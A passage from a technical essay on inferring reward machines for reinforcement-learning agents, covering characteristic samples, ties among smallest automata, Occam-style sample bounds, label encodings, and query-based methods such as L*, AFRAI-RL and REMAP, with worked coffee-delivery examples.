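- show, for each such extension and each state it does not lead to, a continuation that sets the two apart.

A sample that meets these conditions makes the true machine the unique smallest one. The n shortest sequences are all apart from one another, so they lead to n different states. Each one-label extension is apart from all but one of them, so in a machine with n states it can lead to only one state. The five coffee traces satisfy both conditions, with o as the continuation in every case.

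Giantamidis and Tripakis show what can happen when the condition about continuations isn't met. Their target machine has two states that both output 2. They first gave their state-merging algorithm five traces that used every transition, and it returned a wrong machine. No trace included what came after the inputs b, a, so the traces didn't determine which of the two states those inputs lead to. When they extended four of the traces by one input each, the algorithm recovered the target. The wrong machine fit the original five traces and had the same number of states as the target, so the two could not be distinguished by size, and the algorithm's order of merging happened to produce the wrong one.

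Characteristic samples are not especially large. The number of traces grows in proportion to n²L for n states and L labels, whereas the number of possible machines grows exponentially. With three states, three labels and two rewards, there are 6⁹ (about ten million) possible machines, yet the ten traces in the plant example, not counting prefixes of others, are enough to identify one rule. A characteristic sample also makes the search easy. Dumitru and colleagues note that several polynomial-time algorithms can then find a smallest automaton, so the NP-hard cases are those where the sample is not characteristic.

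An agent that is still trying to find the true machine can't check whether it has a characteristic sample, because the conditions refer to that machine. A teacher who knows the machine can assemble such a sample. The five coffee traces are characteristic for the two-state machine, but they would be the same whether or not there was a plant in the room.

### How often machines tie

In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) measured how often more than one smallest automaton fits the same data. They generated random automata over a two-letter alphabet, used them to label random strings, and had a satisfiability solver list every smallest automaton consistent with the labels. After each solution, they added a clause that excluded it and ran the solver again. Each cell in the table shows how many of 100 samples had more than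 one smallest automaton.

| States in the original automaton | 5 strings per state | 10 strings per state | 25 strings per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 43 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

More data makes ties much rarer, but even with 300 strings for a twelve-state automaton, 8 samples in 100 had several smallest automata that fit. An agent's traces contain more information than these strings because they include a reward after every label, rather than one verdict per string. But the strings were random, while an agent tends to repeat whatever has worked.

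The counts also leave out one kind of tie. Some transitions of a fitted automaton may not be used by any string, so they could lead to any state. To avoid listing all these variants, Ulyantsev and colleagues require every unused transition to loop back to the state it starts from. If unused transitions were also given a fixed reward, this convention would reduce the sixteen machines in the plant example to one. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it settles how the plant behaves on those transitions without any evidence.

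When several smallest machines fit the same traces, the solver determines which one is chosen. The joint inference algorithm of Xu and colleagues has no rule for breaking such ties, so two agents with identical records but different solvers can end up with different goals. For example, one might deliver coffee while the other stays beside the coffee machine.

The defaults for unused transitions matter in the same way. If every unused transition loops and earns 0, the agent ignores the plant and walks through it. The state-merging method that Xu and colleagues used in their experiments sends unused transitions to a sink with a fixed but arbitrary output. If that output is 0, both on entering the sink and inside it, the method produces the true three-state machine from the five coffee traces, even though none of the traces touches the plant and a smaller machine also fits them. If the output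 is 1, the method produces a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment the agent touches the plant, so the agent heads straight for it.

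## Whether small size is evidence of truth, and how size is measured

The five coffee traces identify the true machine only if the agent knows that two states are enough, which agents rarely know. Learning theory gives a reason to trust a small machine whatever the size of the true one. If a small machine fits enough independent traces, it will probably predict the rewards correctly in most new traces of the same kind. This argument goes back to a 1987 paper on Occam's razor by Blumer and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether it supports simplicity itself, partly because a machine's size depends on how one writes it down.

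### How many traces a small machine needs

*Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi) states the basic result for any finite list of hypotheses. Applying it to reward machines takes one extra step, because the agent doesn't know in advance how many states its machine will have.

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, so that its traces are independent draws from one distribution. Call a machine bad if it would get at least one reward wrong in more than a fraction ε of new traces.

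1. A bad machine fits a single new trace with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m traces with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). If the agent draws up a list of N machines in advance, the chance that some bad machine on the list fits all m traces is at most N·e^(−εm).
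3. To keep this chance below a chosen failure probability δ, the agent needs m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.
4. To cover every size at once, the agent can allow a failure probability of δ/2 for one-state machines, δ/4 for two-state machines and δ/2^k for machines with k states. These add up to at most δ, and the division adds k ln 2 to the numerator.

With r reward values and l labels, there are N = (k·r)^(k·l) machines with k states, so the requirement is

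m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)/ε.

The table sets both ε and δ to 0.05 and assumes two reward values.

| States | Labels | Machines of that size | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 102 |
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 199 |
| 4 | 4 | about 3 × 10^14 | 781 |
| 500 | 2 | 10^3000 | about 145,000 |

If a two-state machine fits 199 traces, the agent can be 95% confident that the machine makes mistakes in at most 5% of new ones. Going from two states and two labels to four of each multiplies the number of machines by about a trillion, but it multiplies the number of traces needed by only about four, because the formula uses the logarithm of N. As the last row shows, the fact that a tree fits the few hundred traces it merely stores is no reason to trust it on new ones, because many bad machines of the same size might fit them too.

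The guarantee also covers consistent machines larger than the smallest one, but it is weaker for them. With four labels and 781 traces, the guaranteed limit on error for a consistent machine with five states is 6.7% instead of 5%. Li and colleagues give a more general version that allows the learner to return a hypothesis much longer than the true one, as long as its length grows more slowly than the number of examples. They summarize the theorem as showing that compression is enough for learning.

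Size stops mattering if the agent can test its machine on new traces. If the agent chose the machine before those traces arrived, the list of candidates contains only that machine, so N is 1 and the term for unknown size disappears. About 60 new traces without an error then give the same guarantee, whether the machine has two states or 500. Small size is therefore most useful as evidence when traces are scarce and the agent has to use the same ones to choose a machine and judge it.

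### When the agent changes its policy

The guarantee covers new traces from the same distribution, but an agent changes that distribution whenever it changes its policy. Suppose an agent has always collected coffee before going to the office. After 102 such episodes, the one-state proxy has the guarantee in the first row of the table, and it holds as long as the agent keeps collecting coffee first. But if the agent plans with the proxy, it skips the coffee, and the proxy then predicts a wrong reward in every episode.

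A modest change of policy weakens the guarantee less. If the new policy makes every trace at most w times as likely as the old one did, the error is at most w·ε. With w = 3, for example, a 5% bound becomes 15%. If the old policy entered the office empty-handed in 1% of episodes and the new one always does, w is at least 100, so the 5% bound becomes at least 500% and no longer limits the error.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly raised the same problem for learning theory in general. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) reports his objection that the theory's results concern passive prediction, whereas people use beliefs to guide actions, and those actions can change the distribution that the evidence came from. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the theory's scope.

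The joint inference algorithm of Xu and colleagues violates the assumptions in another way, because it keeps only counterexamples. To use the bound, an agent would have to keep all its traces and collect enough of them under one policy.

### Does the argument favour simplicity?

The derivation uses only the length of the list and the fact that the agent drew it up in advance, not the small size of the machines on it. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978 in an early analysis of the same kind, writing that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", since any other set with equally many hypotheses would have given identical results.

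Daniel Herrmann used this observation as an objection in 2020. According to Sterkenburg, he described an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects from small sets of complicated hypotheses, and he proved a parallel guarantee for it. The agent could do the same by picking 256 seven-state machines at random. If one of them fitted 199 traces, it would have the same guarantee as a two-state machine, provided the agent had given those 256 machines the same share of δ as the two-state machines.

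In practice, a lottery list would almost never contain a machine that fits, whereas lists of small machines often do, and the theorem doesn't explain why. Pedro Domingos made a similar objection in 1999. He distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first recommends simple hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself, which he accepted. The second holds that of two hypotheses that fit equally well, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new data. Domingos argued that this version can't be true in general, because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. For the coffee task, one such domain is the environment that rewards only the first delivery.

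Domingos also argued that the learning bounds only help someone who picks a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data and is lucky enough that one of them fits. The bounds don't show which set to pick.

Sterkenburg agrees with these objections but thinks a qualified argument for simplicity still holds. For him, the simplicity that matters is that of a whole class of hypotheses, which he measures by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can classify in every possible way. For the coffee task, let a case be a label sequence, classified by whether its last reward is 1. The one-state machines have VC dimension 2, because they can give any combination of rewards to the sequences c and o, but there are only four of them, too few to produce all eight classifications of three sequences. The machines with at most two states have VC dimension at most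 7, because they have only 148 different behaviours, and classifying eight sequences in every possible way would take 256.

A central theorem of learning theory is that a learner can be guaranteed to come close to the best hypothesis in a class, whatever the distribution of the data, exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the learner needs. Sterkenburg concludes that someone who wants such a guarantee has a reason to express their assumptions as the simplest class they can. However, the best hypothesis in that class may still be a bad one, so what the person already knows about the problem limits how far they should simplify. Without that limit, the best choice would always be a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn.

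Structural risk minimization is a method for learners whose prior knowledge is too vague to settle on one class of hypotheses. The learner ranks several classes and balances their VC dimension against their errors on the data. Choosing the smallest consistent machine resembles a strict form of this method that ranks classes by number of states and allows no errors. In both methods, the ranking is an assumption that the learner brings to the data.

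The evidence that a reward machine is true therefore comes from finding, on a short list drawn up in advance, a machine that fits many varied traces. The machine's small size is not in itself evidence. An engineer who knows that a task's designers wrote a rule with few steps has good reason to use a list of small machines. An agent without that knowledge can still use the list, and still gets the guarantee if a machine on it fits, but the guarantee covers only traces like those the agent has already seen.

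### The same rule in other words

Even if small machines did deserve more trust, we would have to specify the language in which their size is measured. Sterkenburg calls this a deeper problem, because for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another in which it is complex. The standard philosophical example is Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. A speaker who starts with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" has to mention a date to define "green". Aaronson (2011) discusses this riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* as one of several problems that he thinks complexity theory can help us understand, though he doesn't claim that it dissolves any of them.

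Reward machines have the same problem, because their size depends on the labels. Suppose a robot has a weight sensor in its tray and reports three events in place of c and o:

- a pickup, when it reaches the coffee machine with an empty tray;
- a delivery, when it enters the office with coffee;
- a wasted trip, when it enters the office without coffee or reaches the coffee machine while already carrying some.

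| Rule | States with labels c and o | States with the robot's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward each delivery (true rule) | 2 | 1 |
| Reward every office visit (proxy) | 1 | 2 |

With the robot's labels, the true rule becomes the smaller machine. It needs only one state, which outputs 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. The proxy has to output 1 for a wasted trip to the office and 0 for a wasted trip to the coffee machine. Both trips have the same label, so the proxy needs a second state to record whether the tray is full.

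After one delivery, an agent with labels c and o adopts the proxy. The robot saw the same events but has two one-state machines to choose from, the true machine and one that also rewards wasted trips. Both agents chose a smallest machine.

One response is to look for a measure that doesn't depend on the language. Li and colleagues argue that bounds based on length can be poor just because the chosen format is redundant. They instead use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the hypothesis. This doesn't depend on the format used to write hypotheses, but changing the programming language can still change the value by up to a constant. The constant may not matter for large hypotheses, but eight bits are enough to pick out one of the 256 two-state coffee machines, so a constant of a few dozen bits could reorder all of them.

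The VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on how one describes its hypotheses. But Sterkenburg notes that the dependence on language returns when one redescribes the cases, as changing the labels does. "Machines with at most one state" refers to one set of rules with the labels c and o, and to a different set with the robot's labels.

### Counting states or counting rules

Labels also affect a reward machine's size. The standard office gridworld has eight events: coffee, mail, the office, four marked places A to D, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. A label is a set of these events, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labels. An agent that measures size only by counting states treats each label as a separate symbol, so {coffee, mail} is no more related to {coffee} than to {decoration}.

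Suppose the agent has seen nine of the 256 possible labels, the empty one and the eight with a single event, and its traces determine what a two-state machine does with each. The other 247 labels leave 2 × 247 = 494 combinations of state and label open. With two possible next states and two reward values, each combination has four possible entries, so about 10^297 two-state machines fit the traces. In some of them, a cell with both coffee and mail counts as a source of coffee. In others it has no effect, and in others stepping on it gives a reward.

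Not knowing how many labels can occur also affects the sample-size bound. For a two-state machine, the bound is 587 traces if only nine labels can occur, but about 14,300 if all 256 can.

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that treats events separately. Their method is ISA, the one that struggled with noisy labels in the comparison with Prob-IRM. It learns subgoal automata, which have an accepting state for success and usually a rejecting state for failure. Each transition has a condition that requires some events and may forbid others. If no condition holds, the automaton stays where it is. For delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, a smallest automaton has four states:

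| From | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|
| start | coffee and not office | has coffee |
| start | coffee and office | success |
| start | decoration and not coffee | failure |
| has coffee | office | success |
| has coffee | decoration and not office | failure |

Like exact joint inference, ISA minimizes the number of states first. Among automata of that size, a logic-based learning program called ILASP finds one with the fewest transition rules. Each transition adds one rule, and so does each event that its condition requires or forbids.

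This second step determines what happens with labels the agent has never seen. Suppose the traces require a transition on coffee. The condition "coffee" holds for all 128 sets that include coffee, such as {coffee, mail}. Treating {coffee, mail} differently would take an extra rule, which ILASP doesn't add unless the traces require it. The agent therefore assumes that mail makes no difference to picking up coffee.

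That is the right guess if the task is to deliver coffee, but it can be wrong if mail matters. Suppose the agent must deliver both, and has never seen them in the same cell. From the start, its automaton needs one transition to "has coffee" and another to "has mail". Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require the conditions of such transitions to exclude each other, so that the automaton is never in two states at once. The shortest way to do this is to forbid one event in one condition, for example "coffee and not mail" for the first transition and "mail" for the second. When the agent then finds a cell with both, it picks up both, but its automaton moves to "has mail", so the agent goes to fetch coffee that it already has.

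Measuring size by the number of rules also breaks the sixteen-way tie over the potted plant, but it gives the wrong answer. In a subgoal automaton, an event has no effect unless a condition includes it, and including it adds a rule. An agent that has never touched the plant therefore treats it as harmless.

Even the number of states depends on the encoding. ISA needs a limit on the number of transitions from one state to another, and its automata are smallest only relative to that limit. If a delivery can be either coffee or tea, an automaton with a limit of two can use a single "has a drink" state, but with a limit of one it needs separate states for coffee and tea.

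Most rival methods label transitions with whole sets of events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues checked with Xu and colleagues that the machines in joint inference do this, and that the formulas in their diagrams are only shorthand. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise turns each combination of events in the traces into one new event. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues argue that keeping events separate generalizes better, especially when someone wants to reuse an automaton in a task with other events.

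### Experiments with subgoal automata

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in three settings, with 20 runs for each task. The settings were the office, a 39 × 39 crafting grid where the agent visits materials and tools in a set order, and WaterWorld, the game with moving coloured balls. Each search for an automaton had a two-hour limit, and the table gives averages over the runs that stayed within it. The agent in these runs learns a separate policy for each condition and gets extra reward signals to guide it.

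| Task | States | Search time per run | Traces used | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | 4 | 0.4 s | 8.7 | 0 |
| Office: coffee and mail | 6 | 19 s | 29.0 | 0 |
| Office: A, B, C, D in order | 6 | 163 s | 54.9 | 0 |
| Crafting: plank | 3 | 0.2 s | 4.4 | 0 |
| Crafting: gold | 6 | 61 s | 30.6 | 0 |
| Crafting: bed | 7 | 36 min | 37.1 | 5 |
| Crafting: gem | 8 | 103 min | 116.8 | 9 |
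| WaterWorld: red, green, blue | 4 | 3.7 s | 26.9 | 0 |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue, cyan | 5 | 112 s | 61.4 | 0 |

The traces are counterexamples that the agent encountered while learning, so their number is not comparable with the number of independent traces in the sample-size bound. Still, nine traces are very few for a four-state automaton over eight events, and only two or three of the nine were successes. In most tasks, the number of successful traces was close to the number of different routes to the accepting state, and the failures and unfinished episodes were used to refine those routes.

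Agents that learned their automata ended up with nearly the same reward as agents with correct handwritten ones, except in the crafting tasks where searches timed out. The experiments therefore show that the combined measure of states and rules works on tasks like these, but not how much the rule count contributes, because no agent counted only states.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also helped the method by allowing at most one transition from any state to another, shortening the traces, and ruling out conditions that only forbid events. They ruled out cycles too, which suits tasks that end at the first success but would exclude the continuing coffee task, where the machine returns to its first state after every delivery. These restrictions are prior knowledge of the kind Sterkenburg describes, and they reduce the number of candidate machines before any traces are collected.

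The agents trained on 50 different office grids and 100 crafting grids. Using many office grids was partly a precaution against learning automata that are too general. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid where the agent can't reach the office without first crossing the coffee cell, and an agent trained only on that grid learns an automaton that rewards every visit to the office.

### Choosing the events

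Someone has to choose which events the agent detects, and an extra event can make the smallest automaton less useful. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider adding an event g that occurs only when the agent has achieved the goal. A successful coffee trace then ends with the label {office, g}, and the smallest automaton has a single transition to success, on g. No trace can contradict this automaton, but it omits the subgoals of fetching coffee and going to the office, which were the reason for learning an automaton.

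They suggest giving the learner impossible traces as negative examples, such as one in which g occurs before anything else. ILASP can use these examples, and the automaton would then have to include coffee and the office. But the agent can't observe an impossible trace, so it would need a model of its environment to work out which traces are impossible.

Too few events, or wrong ones, can cause the opposite problem, where no machine fits the record, as when a sensor misses the coffee pickup. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) give a ten-cell example in which the agent's estimate of the map wrongly marks two extra cells as offices. They conclude that no reward machine can express the reward in terms of that map.

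As with noisy rewards, the machine may at first just grow to fit the record. Verginis and colleagues warn that the search can build an arbitrarily large machine while looking for one that doesn't exist. They suggest capping the number of states and, once the cap is reached, having the agent fall back on the last machine that worked. If the smallest machine keeps growing, it is therefore worth checking the labels, although a complicated task could also make it grow.

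Verginis and colleagues' main remedy is to correct the labels. For each cell and each event, the agent keeps a probability that the event occurs there and updates it by Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. It fits its machine to the most probable labels. When the probabilities shift far enough, it discards the machine, the q-tables and all stored counterexamples, and starts again with the new labels. They prove that the agent eventually learns the right machine if episodes are long enough and its estimates of the labels eventually become correct.

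Unlike the penalties in Prob-IRM, relearning from scratch allows an exact fit, but it only works if the agent can correct its errors by looking again. It therefore works better for a map of fixed objects than for a sensor that makes random errors during each episode.

### One machine or several

When a task has several reward values, the agent can encode them all in a single reward machine or fit a separate automaton for each value. Each automaton accepts exactly the label sequences whose last step earns its value.

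Suppose delivering coffee to the office earns 1 and delivering mail to the mailroom earns 2. The labels c and o are as before, m means picking up mail, and r means entering the mailroom. The agent has four traces: c, o with rewards 0, 1; m, r with rewards 0, 2; o alone with reward 0; and r alone with reward 0.

The smallest reward machine that fits has two states. An office visit earns something after c but not at the start, so c must lead to the second state. A mailroom visit likewise earns something after m but not at the start, so m must lead to the second state too. That state then means "carrying something", and every two-state machine that fits these traces predicts a reward of 2 for taking coffee to the mailroom, so an agent standing next to the coffee machine would take coffee there.

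With separate automata, the one for coffee deliveries needs three states: empty-handed, carrying coffee and just delivered. The traces don't determine where m leads, but it doesn't have to lead to "carrying coffee", so the correct automaton is among the smallest ones. The same is true of the automaton for mail. Choosing the smallest automata therefore no longer forces the agent to make a mistake, although it could still choose a wrong automaton of the same size.

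The true reward machine for this task has four states, one for each combination of items the agent might be carrying. With ten items, each with its own destination and reward, it would have 2^10 = 1,024 states, while ten separate automata would have 30 in total. For other tasks, the single machine is smaller. If a button gives a reward of 1 for the first press, 2 for the second and so on up to 10 before starting again, one reward machine needs only ten states. Ten separate automata would need 100 in total, because each would have to count all ten presses.

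## Whether the agent will meet the trace that refutes a wrong machine

The smallest machine an agent finds may be wrong, whatever measure of size it uses, and further traces help only if the machine mispredicts one of them. The agent collects those traces by acting. In the joint inference algorithm of Xu and colleagues (JIRP), the current machine state determines which q-table the agent uses to choose its next action. Some errors in the machine therefore lead the agent to a trace that refutes it, while others keep the agent from finding one.

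### Predicting too much reward or too little

The one-state proxy in the coffee task predicts too much reward. An agent that plans with it walks into the office without coffee, expecting a reward of 1, and gets 0. Acting on the proxy therefore gives the agent the evidence it needs to correct the error, provided it can see its rewards.

In a modified task, the agent earns 1 for every office visit, with or without coffee, and 5 for picking up mail (m) while carrying coffee. Nothing uses up the coffee, and there is always more mail. The agent has completed four episodes: o → 1, m → 0, c → 0 and co → 01. The smallest consistent machine has one state and outputs 1 for o and 0 for c and m. The true machine has two states, and the shortest trace that distinguishes the two machines is cm → 05.

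An agent that plans with the one-state machine has no reason to fetch either coffee or mail. It steps in and out of the office and gets the reward it predicted every time, for a return of about 50 with γ = 0.99. If fetching coffee and then reaching the mail takes 20 moves, and the agent then steps off and on the mail cell, the return is about 208. The agent therefore misses three quarters of the available return, and no episode reveals the error because every episode agrees with its machine.

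How much reward the agent loses through such an error depends on the task. With γ = 0.9, as in the earlier examples, the detour would be worth only about 3.6 and staying at the office about 4.7, so the agent would behave correctly even with the wrong machine.

### The odds of an accidental discovery

JIRP's convergence theorem also covers self-concealing errors, because the agent sometimes acts at random and so will eventually produce every attainable sequence, though this may take a very long time.

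Suppose the agent takes a random action at 10% of its steps, choosing equally among four directions, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in its q-table. Each lower-valued action then has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025. If a particular 20-move detour consists entirely of lower-valued actions, the agent completes it with probability 0.025^20, or about 10^−32. Other routes lead to the same cells, but they also require many lower-valued actions.

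The agent's chance of finding a detour depends heavily on its distance. A three-move detour has about a 1 in 64,000 chance per attempt, so an agent with 1,000-step episodes would probably find it within a few hundred episodes.

The agent is also much more likely to find the mail reward early on. Until it learns that the office gives a reward, its q-tables contain only zeros, so it moves at random if it breaks ties at random. On an open grid of 108 cells, a random walk takes at most a few thousand steps on average to reach one given cell and then another. Random movement before the agent settles on a machine is therefore a precaution that takes little time. The agent of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which takes 200,000 random steps before it fits its first machine, would almost certainly have found the mail reward on such a grid. JIRP starts new q-tables after each counterexample, so its agent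 moves at random again for a while, but a self-concealing error produces no counterexample.

### Records collected with a learned machine

Parac and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in work on noisy labels. Once an agent exploits a learned machine, its traces concentrate on near-optimal paths. It may record many successes along one route but almost none of the failures and unfinished episodes that a learner needs to place the intermediate states.

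Their method, Prob-IRM, compensates by generating examples from the current machine. It lists every path from the start state to success or failure, takes every subsequence of the conditions along each path, and converts each subsequence into a trace with the fewest events that satisfy its conditions. It then labels each trace with the outcome the machine predicts. In the experiments, these examples had a quarter the weight of examples from real episodes.

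Suppose the machine's only path to success is coffee (c) and then the office (o). The generated examples are c, o as a success, and c alone and o alone as unfinished episodes. They record that the office alone is not enough, even if the agent stopped going there without coffee long ago. Prob-IRM needs them because it scores a machine on both its length and the examples it fails to explain, so a machine that fails to explain rare examples can still score best. Parac and colleagues note that methods requiring an exact fit don't need generated examples, since they never leave a valid example unexplained just because it is rare.

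However, the generated examples come from the current machine, so they add no new evidence and preserve its mistakes along with whatever it has right. For example, if the machine wrongly rewards any office visit, its only path to success is o, and the method adds "o alone is a success" to the examples.

Prob-IRM also reacts more slowly to a refuting trace. A single surprise might be a sensor error, so the agent looks for a new machine only when its average error since the last search exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the experiments. The error for an episode is the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). If the machine gives this outcome a probability of 99% in ordinary episodes and 1% in surprising ones, the errors are about 0.01 and 4.6, so about one episode in eight has to be surprising before the agent searches again.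 An agent that rarely enters the informative situation can therefore keep a wrong machine even after recording several traces against it.

### When the environment changes

JIRP's guarantee covers only label sequences that are attainable in the training environment. Neider and colleagues point out that infinitely many machines may agree on all of those sequences and differ on others. Attainability depends on the environment's layout and on episode length, since the definition in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* includes only sequences that fit into one episode. Moving a wall or allowing longer episodes can therefore make new sequences attainable that the guarantee doesn't cover.

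Suppose the only way to a locked door is along a corridor with a key on the floor. The agent picks up the key (label k) when it steps on the key's cell and keeps it for the rest of the episode. It earns a reward of 1 each time it uses the door (label d) with the key, and 0 when it tries the door without it.

In this building, d can only occur after k. A one-state machine that outputs 1 for d and 0 for k gives the correct reward for every attainable sequence, and the agent can learn an optimal policy from it. The true machine needs two states because d earns 0 before the first k, but the agent can't discover this by training in this building.

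Then a builder knocks a gap in a wall. The door is now two moves from the start through the gap, or six by the route past the key. Under the one-state machine, the first reward is worth 0.9 by the short route and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, by the long one, so the agent goes through the gap and tries the locked door.

If the agent still observes its rewards, it can correct the error, because the trace d → 0 refutes the machine. Together with kd → 01, this trace leaves sixteen two-state machines, the same number as in the coffee task. The agent then resumes learning, though it may need further counterexamples to identify the true machine among the sixteen.

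Often, though, an agent receives rewards only in training, because they come from a simulator or from a person who scores each episode. After training, the agent observes no rewards that could contradict its machine, so nothing prompts it to revise the machine. It can still learn, because Q-learning for reward machines, in its original form, takes its rewards from the machine's outputs. It will learn the quickest route to the locked door and estimate a high return for going there. An agent whose machine also predicts observations might notice that the door stays shut, but only if its labels record whether the door opens.

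Allowing a larger machine would not have solved the problem. Three rules with at most two states fit every attainable sequence in the original building: the one-state proxy, the true rule, and a rule that counts a failed attempt at the door as picking up the key. The preference for fewer states selects the proxy, and the traces give no reason to choose either of the other two instead.

### Choosing which sequences to ask about

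The agent can also seek the missing traces instead of relying on the machine's small size to make up for them. The classic method is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) explains it as a conversation between a learner and a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks about one sequence of its choice. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample.

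Angluin's method learns automata that accept or reject sequences, but it is easy to adapt to reward machines if the learner uses each membership query to ask for the last reward of a sequence. The learner puts the answers in a table, with one row for each history and one column for each test that could follow it. For the coffee task, the learner would complete the following table.

| History | Reward if c comes next | Reward if o comes next |
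|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |
| c, c | 0 | 1 |
| c, o | 0 | 0 |

The learner starts with the empty history and its two one-label extensions, c and o. The row for o matches the row for the empty history, so the learner treats them as the same state. The row for c is different and becomes a second state, so the learner must also query the extensions of c. Both new rows match existing ones, so every transition now leads to a known state. The learner has the true machine after ten membership queries, and the teacher confirms it.

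If two histories have matching rows but their extensions do not, the learner adds a test that separates them. When it finds a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the table as histories.

In the mail task, the row for c would include an entry for the reward received if m comes next. The learner would therefore query c, m in its first round and discover the reward of 5, although its traces gave it no reason to expect one. L\* chooses queries to complete the table, regardless of whether a sequence looks likely to earn a reward.

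L\* shares JIRP's criterion, returning a machine with the fewest states consistent with the answers, but the two methods collect different evidence.

### When the agent has to find the answers itself

In reinforcement learning there is usually no teacher, so the agent has to find the answers in its environment. Equivalence queries are easier to answer than membership queries, because an agent that acts on a machine comes across counterexamples as it learns. Velasquez and colleagues explain that to answer a membership query about red, blue, red, the agent needs a route through the environment that produces exactly those labels in that order, and it may not know one.

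*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Gaon and Brafman, describes two solutions. In one, the agent tries to produce the queried sequence a limited number of times and then answers the query negatively. This keeps the method practical, but it enters a guess in the table as if it were an observation. In the mail task, an agent that failed to produce c, m in time would repeat the self-concealing error by recording that the sequence earns nothing.

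The other solution is AFRAI-RL, the algorithm in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, which treats each membership query as a small reinforcement learning task. The agent has one q-function for earning rewards under its current machine and another for answering queries. It learns the second from rewards for meeting the query's labels in order. For the query c, m, it would get a reward for reaching the coffee and more for going on to the mail. This makes the detour an ordinary task with two subgoals, whereas random deviations would almost never complete it.

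The tests of AFRAI-RL used a range of tasks in an office grid and a Minecraft-like world. The baselines were JIRP with a satisfiability solver, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues for machines that predict observations, and PPO, a standard neural-network algorithm. AFRAI-RL converged to an optimal policy 88.8% faster than any baseline in the least favourable task, and was the only method to converge in the most favourable. Since JIRP and L\* both look for a smallest automaton, the comparison with JIRP suggests that better-chosen traces can matter a great deal even when the preference for small machines stays the same.

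An agent that answers its own queries can learn only about attainable sequences. In the building with the key, it can't find out what reward it would get for trying the door first, because it can't reach the door without the key.

### Asking a person to compare or advise

A person can answer questions about situations that never occur in training. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) argue that people find it easier to compare two things than to assign a number to either. Their algorithm, REMAP, therefore replaces membership queries with preference queries, in which the teacher says which of two sequences leads to the better final output, or that the two are equally good.

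The learner fills its table with variables instead of rewards. If the teacher rates two sequences as equal, the learner gives them the same variable, and otherwise it records which has the larger value. These comparisons determine which rows match, so the learner can work out states and transitions before it knows the rewards. A solver then assigns values that satisfy the comparisons. When the teacher rejects the resulting machine, it provides a counterexample with its correct value.

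REMAP learns Moore machines, whose outputs depend only on the state, and converts them to reward machines. If the smallest correct Moore machine has n states and there are r possible outputs, REMAP needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries. The coffee task has two possible outputs, and its Moore machine needs three states, including a separate one for having just delivered, so the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. REMAP also makes at most on the order of mn² ln(mn²) preference queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

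A person can't check a machine on every possible sequence, so Hsiung and colleagues also give a version in which the teacher tests a sample. To limit the error rate to ε with failure probability δ, the teacher has to test the learner's kth machine on at least

(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)/ε

sequences. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 74 sequences for the first machine and 116 for the fourth.

The REMAP experiments covered 14 tasks from the office and crafting grids. The version with exact equivalence queries always learns the correct machine. The sampling version ran 100 times per task, and its chance of learning the correct machine approached 1 as the teacher tested more sequences per query. The teacher was a program that had access to the true machine and drew the labels in its test sequences at random, without checking whether an agent could produce them. A test set for the building with the key would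 therefore include sequences that begin with d. If the teacher had sampled from the agent's episodes, every d would have followed a k and the one-state proxy would have passed.

REMAP also assumes the teacher is consistent. One wrong comparison could merge two states that should be separate, or make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

Advice requires less of the person, who only has to indicate which label sequences might earn a positive reward. Neider and colleagues tested their algorithm, AdvisoRL, on an office task. The advice that a reward requires visiting b and then d cut the median number of training steps to 42% of the number without advice, and the solver's time to about 1%. Advice that mentioned only the final place, g, saved some training steps but increased the solver's time, probably because the agent added many more traces to its sample.

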